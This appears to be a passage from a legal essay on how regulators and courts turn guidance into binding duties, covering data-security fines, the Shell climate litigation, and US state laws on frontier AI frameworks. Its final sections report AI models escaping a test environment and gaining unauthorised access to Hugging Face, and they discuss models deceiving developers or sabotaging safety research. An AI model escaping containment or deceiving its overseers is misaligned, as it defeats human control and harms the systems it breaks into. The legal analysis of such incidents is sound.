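By 2022 the ICO was applying the expectation to much smaller organisations. Tuckers, a criminal defence law firm, suffered a ransomware attack in August 2020, and the attackers published 60 bundles of court documents on the dark web. Legal Futures' *Top criminal law firm fined £98,000 for cyber-security "negligence"* reports that the ICO fined the firm £98,000 and called multi-factor authentication "a comparably low-cost preventative measure". The firm could not rely on the basic level of the government's Cyber Essentials scheme as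 a defence. According to The Law Society's *Cyber and data security*, the ICO regards Cyber Essentials as a "base" set of controls, which a firm with such sensitive data should have "surpassed".

Advanced had a better excuse than Tuckers. It had built and tested a working system by May 2021, and the two products that held about 95% of the personal data in its health-care systems already used multi-factor authentication. It had not extended this to its other products because it planned to replace some old ones and thought customers would object. Some users were part-time cleaners or contract workers without a suitable device. The ICO accepted that extending it may have been somewhat complex but called the measure "fundamental". The attacker had entered through a product without it and from there reached the whole health-care environment.

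In April 2025 the ICO fined DPP Law, which later lost its appeal. The firm had left one rarely used administrator account without multi-factor authentication, according to ITPro's *Hacked law firm 'didn't think it was a data breach'*. In 2018 a company that had protected most of its accounts would have been ahead of many others, but by 2025 one unprotected account could contribute to a fine, even though article 32 had not been amended.

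In the Advanced notice, the ICO did not cite its own earlier notices as proof that the measure had become standard. It cited British Airways, Marriott and Interserve, a construction company fined in 2022, only to check that the fine was proportionate, and it misdated the British Airways decision by four years. In June 2025 Capita argued for a smaller fine by comparing its proposed fine with those of British Airways and Marriott. In its October notice, the ICO declined to compare the cases because their circumstances differed. Lawyers can learn from British penalty notices what the ICO expects, but the notices fall short of the "common law" that Solove and Hartzog saw in FTC settlements, because the ICO does not treat them as precedents on security.

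### French passwords

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has put figures on a similar expectation. Its 2017 recommendation on passwords called for at least twelve characters of four kinds where the password was the only protection. In 2022 it replaced this with a measure of how hard a password is to guess, called entropy. For a randomly chosen password of *L* characters, each drawn from *N* possibilities, the entropy in bits is

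*E* = *L* × log<sub>2</sub> *N*.

The CNIL recommends about 80 bits of entropy for a password used alone, and about 50 if the system also limits repeated attempts. Twelve characters drawn from a set of 99 letters, digits and symbols give about 80 bits (12 × 6.63). Organisations can reach the same level with a longer password made from fewer kinds of character, so the newer recommendation gives them more choice.

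In November 2022 the CNIL fined Discord, an American messaging company, €800,000 for several breaches of the GDPR. One was that Discord accepted six-character passwords made of letters and digits, which have at most about 36 bits of entropy. The CNIL applied its 2017 recommendation. It usually reasons that the recommendation is not binding but describes elementary precautions that reflect the state of the art. The recommendation therefore serves as evidence of which measures are appropriate, and because it sets numerical thresholds, a company that falls below them will find that hard to explain away.

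The CNIL has continued to focus on how people log in. In January 2026 it fined the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free a total of €42 million after an attacker reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts. It found that their login procedure for remote network access was not robust enough and their detection of unusual behaviour was ineffective. Later that month it fined France Travail, the public employment agency, €5 million. The agency had identified most of the appropriate measures in its risk assessments but had not put them in place, much as Capita had left its testers' warnings unresolved.

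### When courts look past the guidance

French judges have limited what the CNIL can achieve with guidance alone. In its 2019 guidelines on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, the CNIL stated that a website could not refuse entry to people who rejected cookies. The Council of State annulled that part in June 2020, holding that the CNIL could not use a soft-law document to derive a general and absolute ban from the GDPR's requirement that consent be free. The case concerned consent, but the same principle would apply to security guidance, such as a password recommendation that the CNIL treated as a fixed rule.

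German civil courts have mostly had to decide without a settled standard. In a 2023 case in Karlsruhe, a company bought a used car for €13,500 but paid a fraudster who had emailed it a false invoice. The company blamed the seller's email security. The appeal court found no specific legal requirements for business email outside the scope of laws such as the GDPR. It asked what security the parties could legitimately expect and what was reasonable, and held that the seller did not have to use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

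In December 2024 an appeal court in Schleswig reached the opposite result for a private customer who had paid a bill of about €15,000 that a fraudster had altered. The GDPR did apply in this case. Relying on the CJEU's ruling about the burden of proof, the court held that ordinary encryption between mail servers was not enough for an invoice of that size, and that the customer did not have to pay again.

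Many small businesses send invoices by ordinary email, so the Schleswig court in effect held that a whole trade had fallen behind in its precautions, as Learned Hand had held of the tugboat owners. The British tribunal in the DPP Law appeal also made its own finding about what was appropriate. Following the guidance therefore does not guarantee that a company will win in court, and a company that departs from it can still explain why.

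### Hindsight

The ICO's notices give critics some grounds to say that it judges security with hindsight. It used Capita's repairs after the attack as evidence that the company could have acted sooner. Capita had started to separate its administrator accounts during the recovery and had more than doubled its number of security analysts by early 2024. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging defendants from making them. They do allow such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes this, and the ICO used Capita's repairs mainly to show feasibility.

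The ICO also cited version 8.1 of the CIS Controls, which appeared in June 2024, more than a year after the attack. It noted that the relevant requirements had been in the Controls since 2015, which is a good answer to the objection that this version came too late to apply. The NCSC had also published its advice on restricting administrator accounts in February 2018, three months before the GDPR applied and five years before the attack.

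Evidence of what the company knew at the time protects against hindsight better than any published document. Capita's testers had reported the weakness in its administrator accounts in August 2022, and again in January and February 2023. Capita resolved one of these findings on 22 March 2023, the day the attack began, and another was still unresolved. The testers had found the risk in other parts of the business, but the remedy was the same.

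Liability based on internal warnings can discourage companies from looking for problems, as the SeaWorld and Pretty Polly cases showed. The ICO reduced this effect by also faulting Capita for never testing the systems the data came from. A company that avoids testing to avoid bad news would be open to the same criticism.

Tuckers has a stronger complaint about hindsight. Investigators could not determine how the attackers had got in, according to *UK's ICO hits criminal defense firm Tuckers Solicitors with monetary penalty* (2022). Legal IT Insider's *Failure to patch and introduce MFA led to £98k ICO fine* reports that the firm had taken five months to patch a serious flaw, and that exploiting a username and password was "one of two possible entry methods". Multi-factor authentication might therefore have made no difference. But article 32 requires appropriate security whether or not a gap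 causes a breach. A person claiming compensation would still have to show that the gap caused the damage.

### Too many standards

The ICO listed five sets of standards and frameworks as relevant to Capita, then drew on Microsoft's guidance, an American government advisory and other documents. In a footnote, the ICO said it had listed only the standards Capita had not met and made no comment on Capita's compliance with other parts of them. A company could therefore follow hundreds of recommendations and find only the ones it missed in the notice.

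This matters more where the documents differ, or where one document sets different levels for different organisations, than where they agree. NCSC, Microsoft and CIS all advise organisations to restrict administrator accounts, so Capita could not say it had followed one respectable authority instead of another. The CIS Controls, however, have three levels, and the ICO assigned Capita to the most demanding because of its expertise and the amount of sensitive data it held. That seems right for a company that sold security monitoring to others, but a medium-sized firm could not be sure in advance where the ICO would place it.

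An approved code of conduct under the GDPR could help by telling an industry which documents apply to it, but under article 32(3), following the code would be only one element in a company's favour.

### Fining only the firms that were breached

Capita complained that the ICO had held it to a different standard from similar businesses that suffered comparable attacks. The ICO answered that it considers each incident on its facts and may choose which to investigate. Neither addressed the larger group of companies that have the same weaknesses but have not been attacked. They also break article 32, but the ICO is unlikely to hear of them because they have no breach to report.

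Luck also affects the size of the fine, because the ICO counts the people whose data the attacker took, as well as those whose data was at risk, when it assesses seriousness. It found no evidence of significant actual harm at Capita, or of any actual harm to individuals at Advanced, but considered the potential harm serious in both cases.

A regulator can reduce this element of luck by inspecting companies that have not reported a breach, as the CNIL did with Discord. But a website's password rules are easier to check from outside than the administrator accounts of a company with 34,000 employees, and a regulator with limited staff will learn more from a breach that has already exposed the weaknesses.

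The selection also weakens deterrence. Suppose that a security measure costs £1 million and that a company without it has a 1 in 50 chance of a fine. The fine would have to exceed £50 million to justify the measure on its own, far more than Capita paid. Breaches also bring other costs. Advanced told the ICO that responding to the attack had cost it more than £21 million, almost seven times its fine, and nearly 4,000 people have sued Capita in the High Court.

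## Climate cases and international guidance, 2021 to 2026

No regulator supervises a company's total contribution to climate change as the ICO supervises data security, so campaigners have asked civil courts to find a duty in general law. The best-known case began in April 2019, when Milieudefensie (the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth), other groups and more than 17,000 individuals sued Shell. They relied on article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, which makes it unlawful to act against "what is generally accepted according to unwritten law". This standard of care is even less specific than "appropriate measures", and no statute specified how far an oil company had to cut its emissions.

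The claimants used documents that do not bind companies to specify what the duty required. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, businesses should avoid infringing human rights and address any harm they are involved in. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, issued to companies by the governments of mostly rich countries, contain similar recommendations. The figures came from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

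### How the district court reached 45%

In May 2021 The Hague's district court ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations (scope 1), from the energy it buys (scope 2) and from others in its supply chain, above all the customers who burn its fuel (scope 3). Scope 3 made up about 85% of the total. The judgment, published in English as Milieudefensie's *Verdict Climatecase Shell* (2021), considers fourteen factors, but the main argument has six steps:

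1. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies. Their values can still help a judge to interpret an open duty between private parties, and dangerous climate change threatens the right to life and the right to private and family life.
2. The UN Guiding Principles expect companies to respect these rights whatever national law requires. The court acknowledged that the principles create no binding obligations, but thought them so widely endorsed that it did not matter whether Shell had accepted them.
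3. The principles apply to a company's whole value chain, so Shell has some responsibility for its customers' emissions.
4. The goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement, to keep warming well below 2°C and aim for 1.5°C, represent a universally accepted view of what is needed.
5. According to the IPCC, the world has a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C if net emissions fall by 45% between 2010 and 2030.
6. A University of Oxford review of net-zero guidelines found broad agreement that every company should work towards net zero independently, and that those with more capacity should do more. Shell therefore had to do its part, and the court set that part at 45%.

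The last step is the weakest. The court conceded that the IPCC does not divide the global cut among companies and that the Oxford review had found no agreed method for doing so. It wrote twice that it was not formulating a legally binding standard, but its order made the global average binding on Shell.

The court moderated the order in some ways. The claimants wanted a 45% cut without offsetting, relying on a report by the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets. The court refused because this went beyond the general consensus. It also required Shell to achieve the reduction only in its own operations, and to make a "significant" best effort for its suppliers and customers.

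### Why the appeal court dropped the figure

Shell appealed, and The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) set the order aside that November. It still agreed with the district court that Shell had a duty, because companies that contribute significantly to climate change and can help combat it must limit their emissions, even if no legislation requires it. The court based this duty on human rights, the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. Since 2023 the official commentary on the OECD Guidelines has called on companies to set reduction targets, including for scope 3 where applicable. The court also noted that Shell had endorsed the Guiding Principles and the 2011 version of the OECD Guidelines, which made it harder for the company to call them irrelevant.

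Shell argued that only legislators could balance the interests involved, and that they had chosen not to set reduction percentages for individual companies. The court replied that neither the EU nor the Netherlands had declared its climate legislation exhaustive, so a company could obey all of it and still breach the unwritten duty.

Shell won on scopes 1 and 2 because of its own published target. It had promised to halve these emissions by 2030 compared with 2016, equivalent to a 48% cut from 2019, and had achieved 31% by the end of 2023. The claimants objected that Shell had weakened targets before, but the court did not think this made a breach likely enough to justify an order.

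The main dispute was over scope 3 emissions, for which the court could not find a percentage that applied to Shell. The IPCC's 45% reduction is an average across all countries, sectors and fuels, and Shell sells no coal. Suppose a power station emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from another supplier's coal, and switching to Shell's gas would halve this. Global emissions would fall by 5 million tonnes, while Shell's scope 3 emissions would rise by 5 million. An order based on the global average could discourage Shell from making that sale.

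The court then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. The claimants had converted several experts' estimates to a 2019 baseline, which put the required cut in oil at between 28.5% and 51.7%, and in gas at between 30.1% and 50.5%. Shell disputed the conversion. In 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA) had projected cuts of 35% for oil and 18% for gas by 2030, but its 2023 update changed these to 28% and 23%. The court would not turn a changing forecast into a legal standard for one company, a use the IEA had never intended.

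The claimants also invoked the precautionary principle, which allows action against a danger before the science is certain. The court answered that the danger of carbon emissions was undisputed and that the uncertainty was about which standard applied to Shell. It said the principle did not justify resolving that uncertainty against a private company.

Finally, the court doubted that an order would work. About two-thirds of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions come from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. Shell could comply by reselling less, and other traders would probably take over the business. The appeal court agreed with the district court that every reduction in emissions helps, but found no proof that lower sales by one trader would reduce emissions.

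### When a document can supply a number

Dutch courts had already taken a percentage from climate science in *Urgenda*, where the Supreme Court (2019) upheld an order requiring the state to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by 25% by the end of 2020. There was an international consensus that industrialised countries, as a group, should cut theirs by 25% to 40%. The Supreme Court could treat the bottom of that range as an absolute minimum for the Netherlands because the country belonged to that group and the 25% figure was in line with the targets the government itself considered necessary for later years.

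The appeal court could perhaps have done the same with Shell. The claimants' fallback request was for a 25% cut, which was lower than every figure in their table. The court's reluctance is easier to defend for gas, where both IEA figures were below 25%, than for oil, where both were above it. Even for oil, though, Shell had argued that the EU's climate package would reduce oil by only 12% by 2030. A minimum works only if the parties accept the bottom of the range or the judge has good grounds for rejecting the lower estimates.

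The cases suggest that soft law can more easily establish a duty than quantify it. The Guiding Principles, the OECD Guidelines and many private initiatives all state that large companies should reduce the harm they cause, and a judge can rely on that agreement without settling the details. But a judge can take a number from such documents only if somebody worked it out for that kind of defendant. The British guidance on installing critical updates within fourteen days was written for organisations like Advanced, and the EU's industrial emission limits come from a procedure that sets them for each type of plant, but nobody had done similar work for oil companies.

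### Before the Dutch Supreme Court

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. The hearing was billed as the first time that a country's highest court would consider a company's responsibility to curb emissions (Clark, 2026, *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions*). Milieudefensie (2026) argued at the hearing that there was a solid legal basis for imposing a specific percentage on Shell. Shell maintained that lawmakers, not courts, should set such limits (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*).

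Shell (2026) notes that the Supreme Court will review whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. The court will not reassess the experts' figures, so even a win for Milieudefensie might lead to another hearing before a lower court instead of an immediate order. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecast an opinion from the court's Advocate General in late 2026 or early 2027, and a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. That would leave less than four years before the 2030 deadline.

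The law firm Freshfields attributes Shell's success on appeal largely to the claimants' narrow focus on a specific reduction target. In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed a second suit, over Shell's plans to increase gas production and not reduce oil production. It cites Shell's interest in 700 untapped oil and gas fields, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands NGO files lawsuit against Shell over announced plans* (2026). The appeal court had said that investment in new fields might conflict with Shell's duty, but did not have to decide the point. A judge may find it easier to rule on whether a company should open new fields than to set a percentage cut for all its emissions, although Shell can again argue that competitors would supply the fuel instead.

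### Due diligence as a duty of states

Many treaties require states to act with "due diligence", international law's version of reasonable care, which means making a genuine and sufficient effort to prevent a harm. Grandits (2023) explains in *Discretion in International Environmental Law* that this duty differs from an obligation of result in what proves a breach. If a state has promised a result, the accuser only has to show that the result did not occur, whereas under due diligence the accuser has to show that the state's efforts were inadequate for a country with its resources and abilities.

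Treaties often express this duty with phrases such as "as far as possible and as appropriate". Grandits thinks these phrases let a state choose its measures but not decide how much protection is enough, which others can judge objectively. The World Heritage Convention, for example, requires states to take effective measures to protect natural sites, as far as possible and as appropriate for each country. When armed conflict reached national parks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the treaty's committee called on the government to protect them with its army, a measure the drafters could hardly have written into the treaty in 1972.

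States can also use flexible wording to avoid commitment. During negotiations on a convention to protect migratory species, the United States and other countries pushed to replace a duty to protect habitats with one to "endeavour to" protect them. Under that wording, a state accused of breaching the duty can argue that it tried to comply.

Human rights law now limits this freedom on climate change. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that states have little discretion over whether to commit to combating climate change but wide discretion over the means. It found against Switzerland partly because the country had not quantified its emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The court did not set a limit itself, but a state that never calculates one may now be in breach for that reason.

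### The two advisory opinions

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered the same problem in an advisory opinion in May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take all "necessary" measures against marine pollution. The tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution because they warm and acidify the sea. It also held that the duty is one of due diligence, and described the standard as stringent because the harm could be serious and irreversible.

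The tribunal said that states must determine objectively what is necessary, rather than each deciding for itself. They must take into account the best available science, for which the tribunal relied heavily on the IPCC. They must also consider international rules and standards, including the 1.5°C goal and the timetable for reaching it. Complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough to satisfy the convention. As in the Shell case, scientific reports helped to define a binding duty, although the reports themselves were not legally binding.

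The International Court of Justice (ICJ) went further in July 2025, answering questions from the UN General Assembly after a campaign led by Vanuatu. It held that customary international law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

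Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate plan, but the ICJ held that a plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and that the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Many governments had assumed that the content was up to them. The agreement itself only commits countries to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C, but the court concluded from decisions the parties had taken at later climate conferences that 1.5°C had become their primary goal. Such decisions are not normally binding by themselves, but they can be evidence of how the parties interpret a binding treaty.

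Neither court calculated how much any particular country must cut. The best available science can show that a plan is plainly inadequate, but it cannot by itself divide a global total between rich and poor countries, because that depends on fairness as well as physics. A claimant in a national court will still have to argue for a particular share.

An advisory opinion is not binding, even on the body that requested it. But the treaties and customary rules it interprets are binding, and a government that rejects the interpretation has to explain why the judges were wrong. In 2021 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal treated an ICJ advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands as authoritative in a dispute between Mauritius and the Maldives, although the Maldives objected that such opinions are not binding.

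These opinions apply less directly to companies because the duties belong to states. A national judge may still use the opinions to interpret an open-textured duty of care, as the Dutch courts did with human rights treaties. Milieudefensie cited the ICJ's opinion in its oral argument to the Dutch Supreme Court, which is free to decide how much weight to give it.

### From guidance to statute

Some legislators have turned the idea behind the UN Guiding Principles into law. France did so in March 2017 for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide. These companies must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" with reasonable measures to identify and prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan must cover their subsidiaries, as well as subcontractors and suppliers with which they have an established relationship. If a company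 ignores a formal notice for three months, a court can order it to comply. People harmed by a company's failure to comply with the law can sue for damages.

Parliament had also included fines of up to €10 million, which could triple if the failure caused damage. France's Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect. It considered terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" and "human rights" too vague to support a punishment, but allowed civil liability based on the same words. American courts drew a similar line in *Wyndham* and *LabMD*, where a vague duty could support a lawsuit but not an order backed by penalties.

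French judges have also hesitated to fill in the details. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to produce a more precise map of its risks and to base its checks on suppliers on that map. It refused to dictate specific measures, which it left to the company. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. The law has also reached the oil industry. Campaigners and French local authorities sued TotalEnergies in 2020, relying partly on the vigilance law. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that the company must account for the emissions produced when customers burn its oil and gas, according to Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

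The EU adopted a similar law for the whole bloc, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in June 2024. It drew heavily on the UN and OECD documents and applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €450 million. These companies had to look for and address harm in their own operations and much of their supply chains. They also had to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan, using best efforts to make their business compatible with the 1.5°C goal. The plan had to contain absolute emission targets only "where appropriate", and the preamble described the duty as one of means, not results. The legislators therefore also avoided setting a percentage for each company.

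Much of this did not survive. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the directive, citing the burden on business, and in April the EU postponed the first deadlines by a year. The final amendments, adopted in February 2026, made four main changes:

| | Directive of 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
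| Climate transition plan | Required | No longer required |
| Civil liability | Common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

Companies now have until July 2029 to comply. The remaining duty to look for and address harm still follows the Guiding Principles but applies to far fewer companies.

The cuts could help either side in the Shell case. The appeal court had cited the directive, among other laws and guidelines, as evidence that companies have some responsibility for their customers' emissions. Shell can now argue that the EU considered a climate duty for individual companies and removed it. Milieudefensie can reply that the appeal court derived Shell's duty from human rights and soft law, and expressly held that the duty exists even where legislation does not impose it. Milieudefensie's argument seems stronger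 on whether Shell has a duty at all, because the EU repealed its own requirement without prohibiting national courts from finding another. But the transition plan requirement would have made Shell set and justify its own targets, and without it a court has less basis for deciding how much Shell must do.

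## From company pledges to American state law, 2023 to 2026

Shell won part of its appeal because it had already published a target for its emissions and was on course to meet it. Developers of the most capable AI models have also published limits on their own conduct, beginning in September 2023 with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. No law required that policy, but since January 2026 California has been able to seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027.

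### What the companies promised

Most frontier safety frameworks have four elements:

- Capability thresholds describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.
- Evaluations are the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold.
- Safeguards are the protections a model needs once it gets there. They include measures against misuse and security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.
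- Conditions for stopping commit the company to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into levels loosely based on the safety levels of biology laboratories. The company promised to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold. It also promised to pause training if it could not protect a model adequately.

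OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents over the following eight months. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to publish frameworks and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, counts twenty signatories and places these commitments among the lightest of the nine. Having a framework became normal practice, but there was no standard content because each company chose its own thresholds.

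A recent case suggests that the conditions for stopping can have some effect. OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capability, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, and said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By then California law required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the pause is not clear evidence of how well a purely voluntary promise works.

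### The duty that California rejected

In 2024 California nearly imposed an open-textured duty on AI developers directly. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms. They would also have needed a safety protocol before training began, the ability to shut a model down, risk assessments and outside audits (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

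The bill would also have put the evidence route into statute. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have had to consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of comparable developers. These factors would not have been conclusive. A developer would have gained little by promising less than its competitors, because a court could have held the difference against it, much as Learned Hand compared the tugs without radios to those that had them.

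Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), other critics feared that the bill's fixed threshold for deciding which models it covered would become obsolete, catching routine work while missing smaller models with worrying capabilities. The duty to be able to shut a model down was especially controversial, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer state bills it compared.

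### SB 53 and the company's own words

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended that the state "trust but verify". Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would base a narrower bill, SB 53, on the report's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

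The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. Such a company must:

1. Write and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights, and risks from using its models internally.
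2. Put the framework into practice and comply with it.
3. Review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
4. Publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the steps taken under the framework.
5. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

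A company that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the first of the ten subjects as "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company only has to describe how it "approaches" this, so the provision does less to make outside standards binding than its wording suggests. The act does not name a standard or require a company to adopt any. A developer could explain that it had considered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and used only parts of it. The Assembly committee acknowledged this during the bill's passage, noting that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans.

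SB 53 therefore holds developers to their own promises. Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test every model's hacking ability before release, while another promises to use outside experts "where appropriate". If both release a model without an outside test, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not, even if the second company's model is more dangerous. The law lists subjects that every framework must address, including outside assessment, but it sets no minimum level of protection.

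The act makes a company's promise easier to enforce than ordinary consumer law does. The attorney general has to show only that the company departed from its framework, not that the framework misled a customer. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. A company can defend such a statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the act offers no similar defence for a breach of the framework. An honest mistake might still reduce the penalty.

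A non-binding document could become binding in one limited area, incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal guidance on reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's rules. A developer that chooses to follow the guidance counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, but breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard. This would combine a safe harbour with incorporation, but only for companies that opt in.

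### New York and Illinois add deadlines and audits

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047 in prohibiting developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought it much closer to SB 53.

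New York's law differs from California's mainly in requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and companies can already register with the state.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

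| | Status | Main duty | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Take reasonable care and follow a safety protocol | Required |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Optional, but the company must disclose its use of outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Optional |
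| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Required every year from 2028 |

A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own protocols, but the final text dropped them, according to CSIS.

An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework can find breaches but cannot tell whether the framework's commitments are too weak. Where a framework is vague, auditors will probably take their criteria from technical standards and other developers' practices. Audits could therefore give outside standards a role under a law that does not require them, as happened when Wyndham's settlement relied on audits under the payment card standard. In 2026 Governor Newsom of California signed SB 813, which sets up a scheme for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405,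 which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An analysis of SB 813 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compares the verification organisations to super-auditors that can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance.

### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides' arguments. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classified it as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model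 without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, although it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

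The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. If a company can wait until it releases the model to decide what its promise means, the promise hardly restrains it. But a court would be reluctant to penalise a company for breaching a clause that reasonable readers understood differently. SB 53 does not specify whether the company or the public should bear the consequences of unclear drafting. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed.

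### Why SB 53 did not reach the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, criticising it for not confirming that its testing environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). But California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

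The explanation lies in how the act defines a "critical safety incident". The definition covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
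- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

An intrusion that injures no one and does limited damage falls outside the first three categories. Whether it falls within the deception category is more debatable, but that category still requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

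The July 2025 draft defined incidents more broadly. It counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and its deception category did not require an increased catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later noted that legislators had since amended the bill to address opponents' concerns. The narrow definition of incidents therefore caused the reporting gap, which California could close without changing how it treats frameworks.

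The reporting rule also does not settle whether OpenAI violated its framework. SB 53 requires a framework to address the internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. To show a violation, the attorney general would have to find a promise about testing environments in OpenAI's framework that was specific enough for the company to have broken it.

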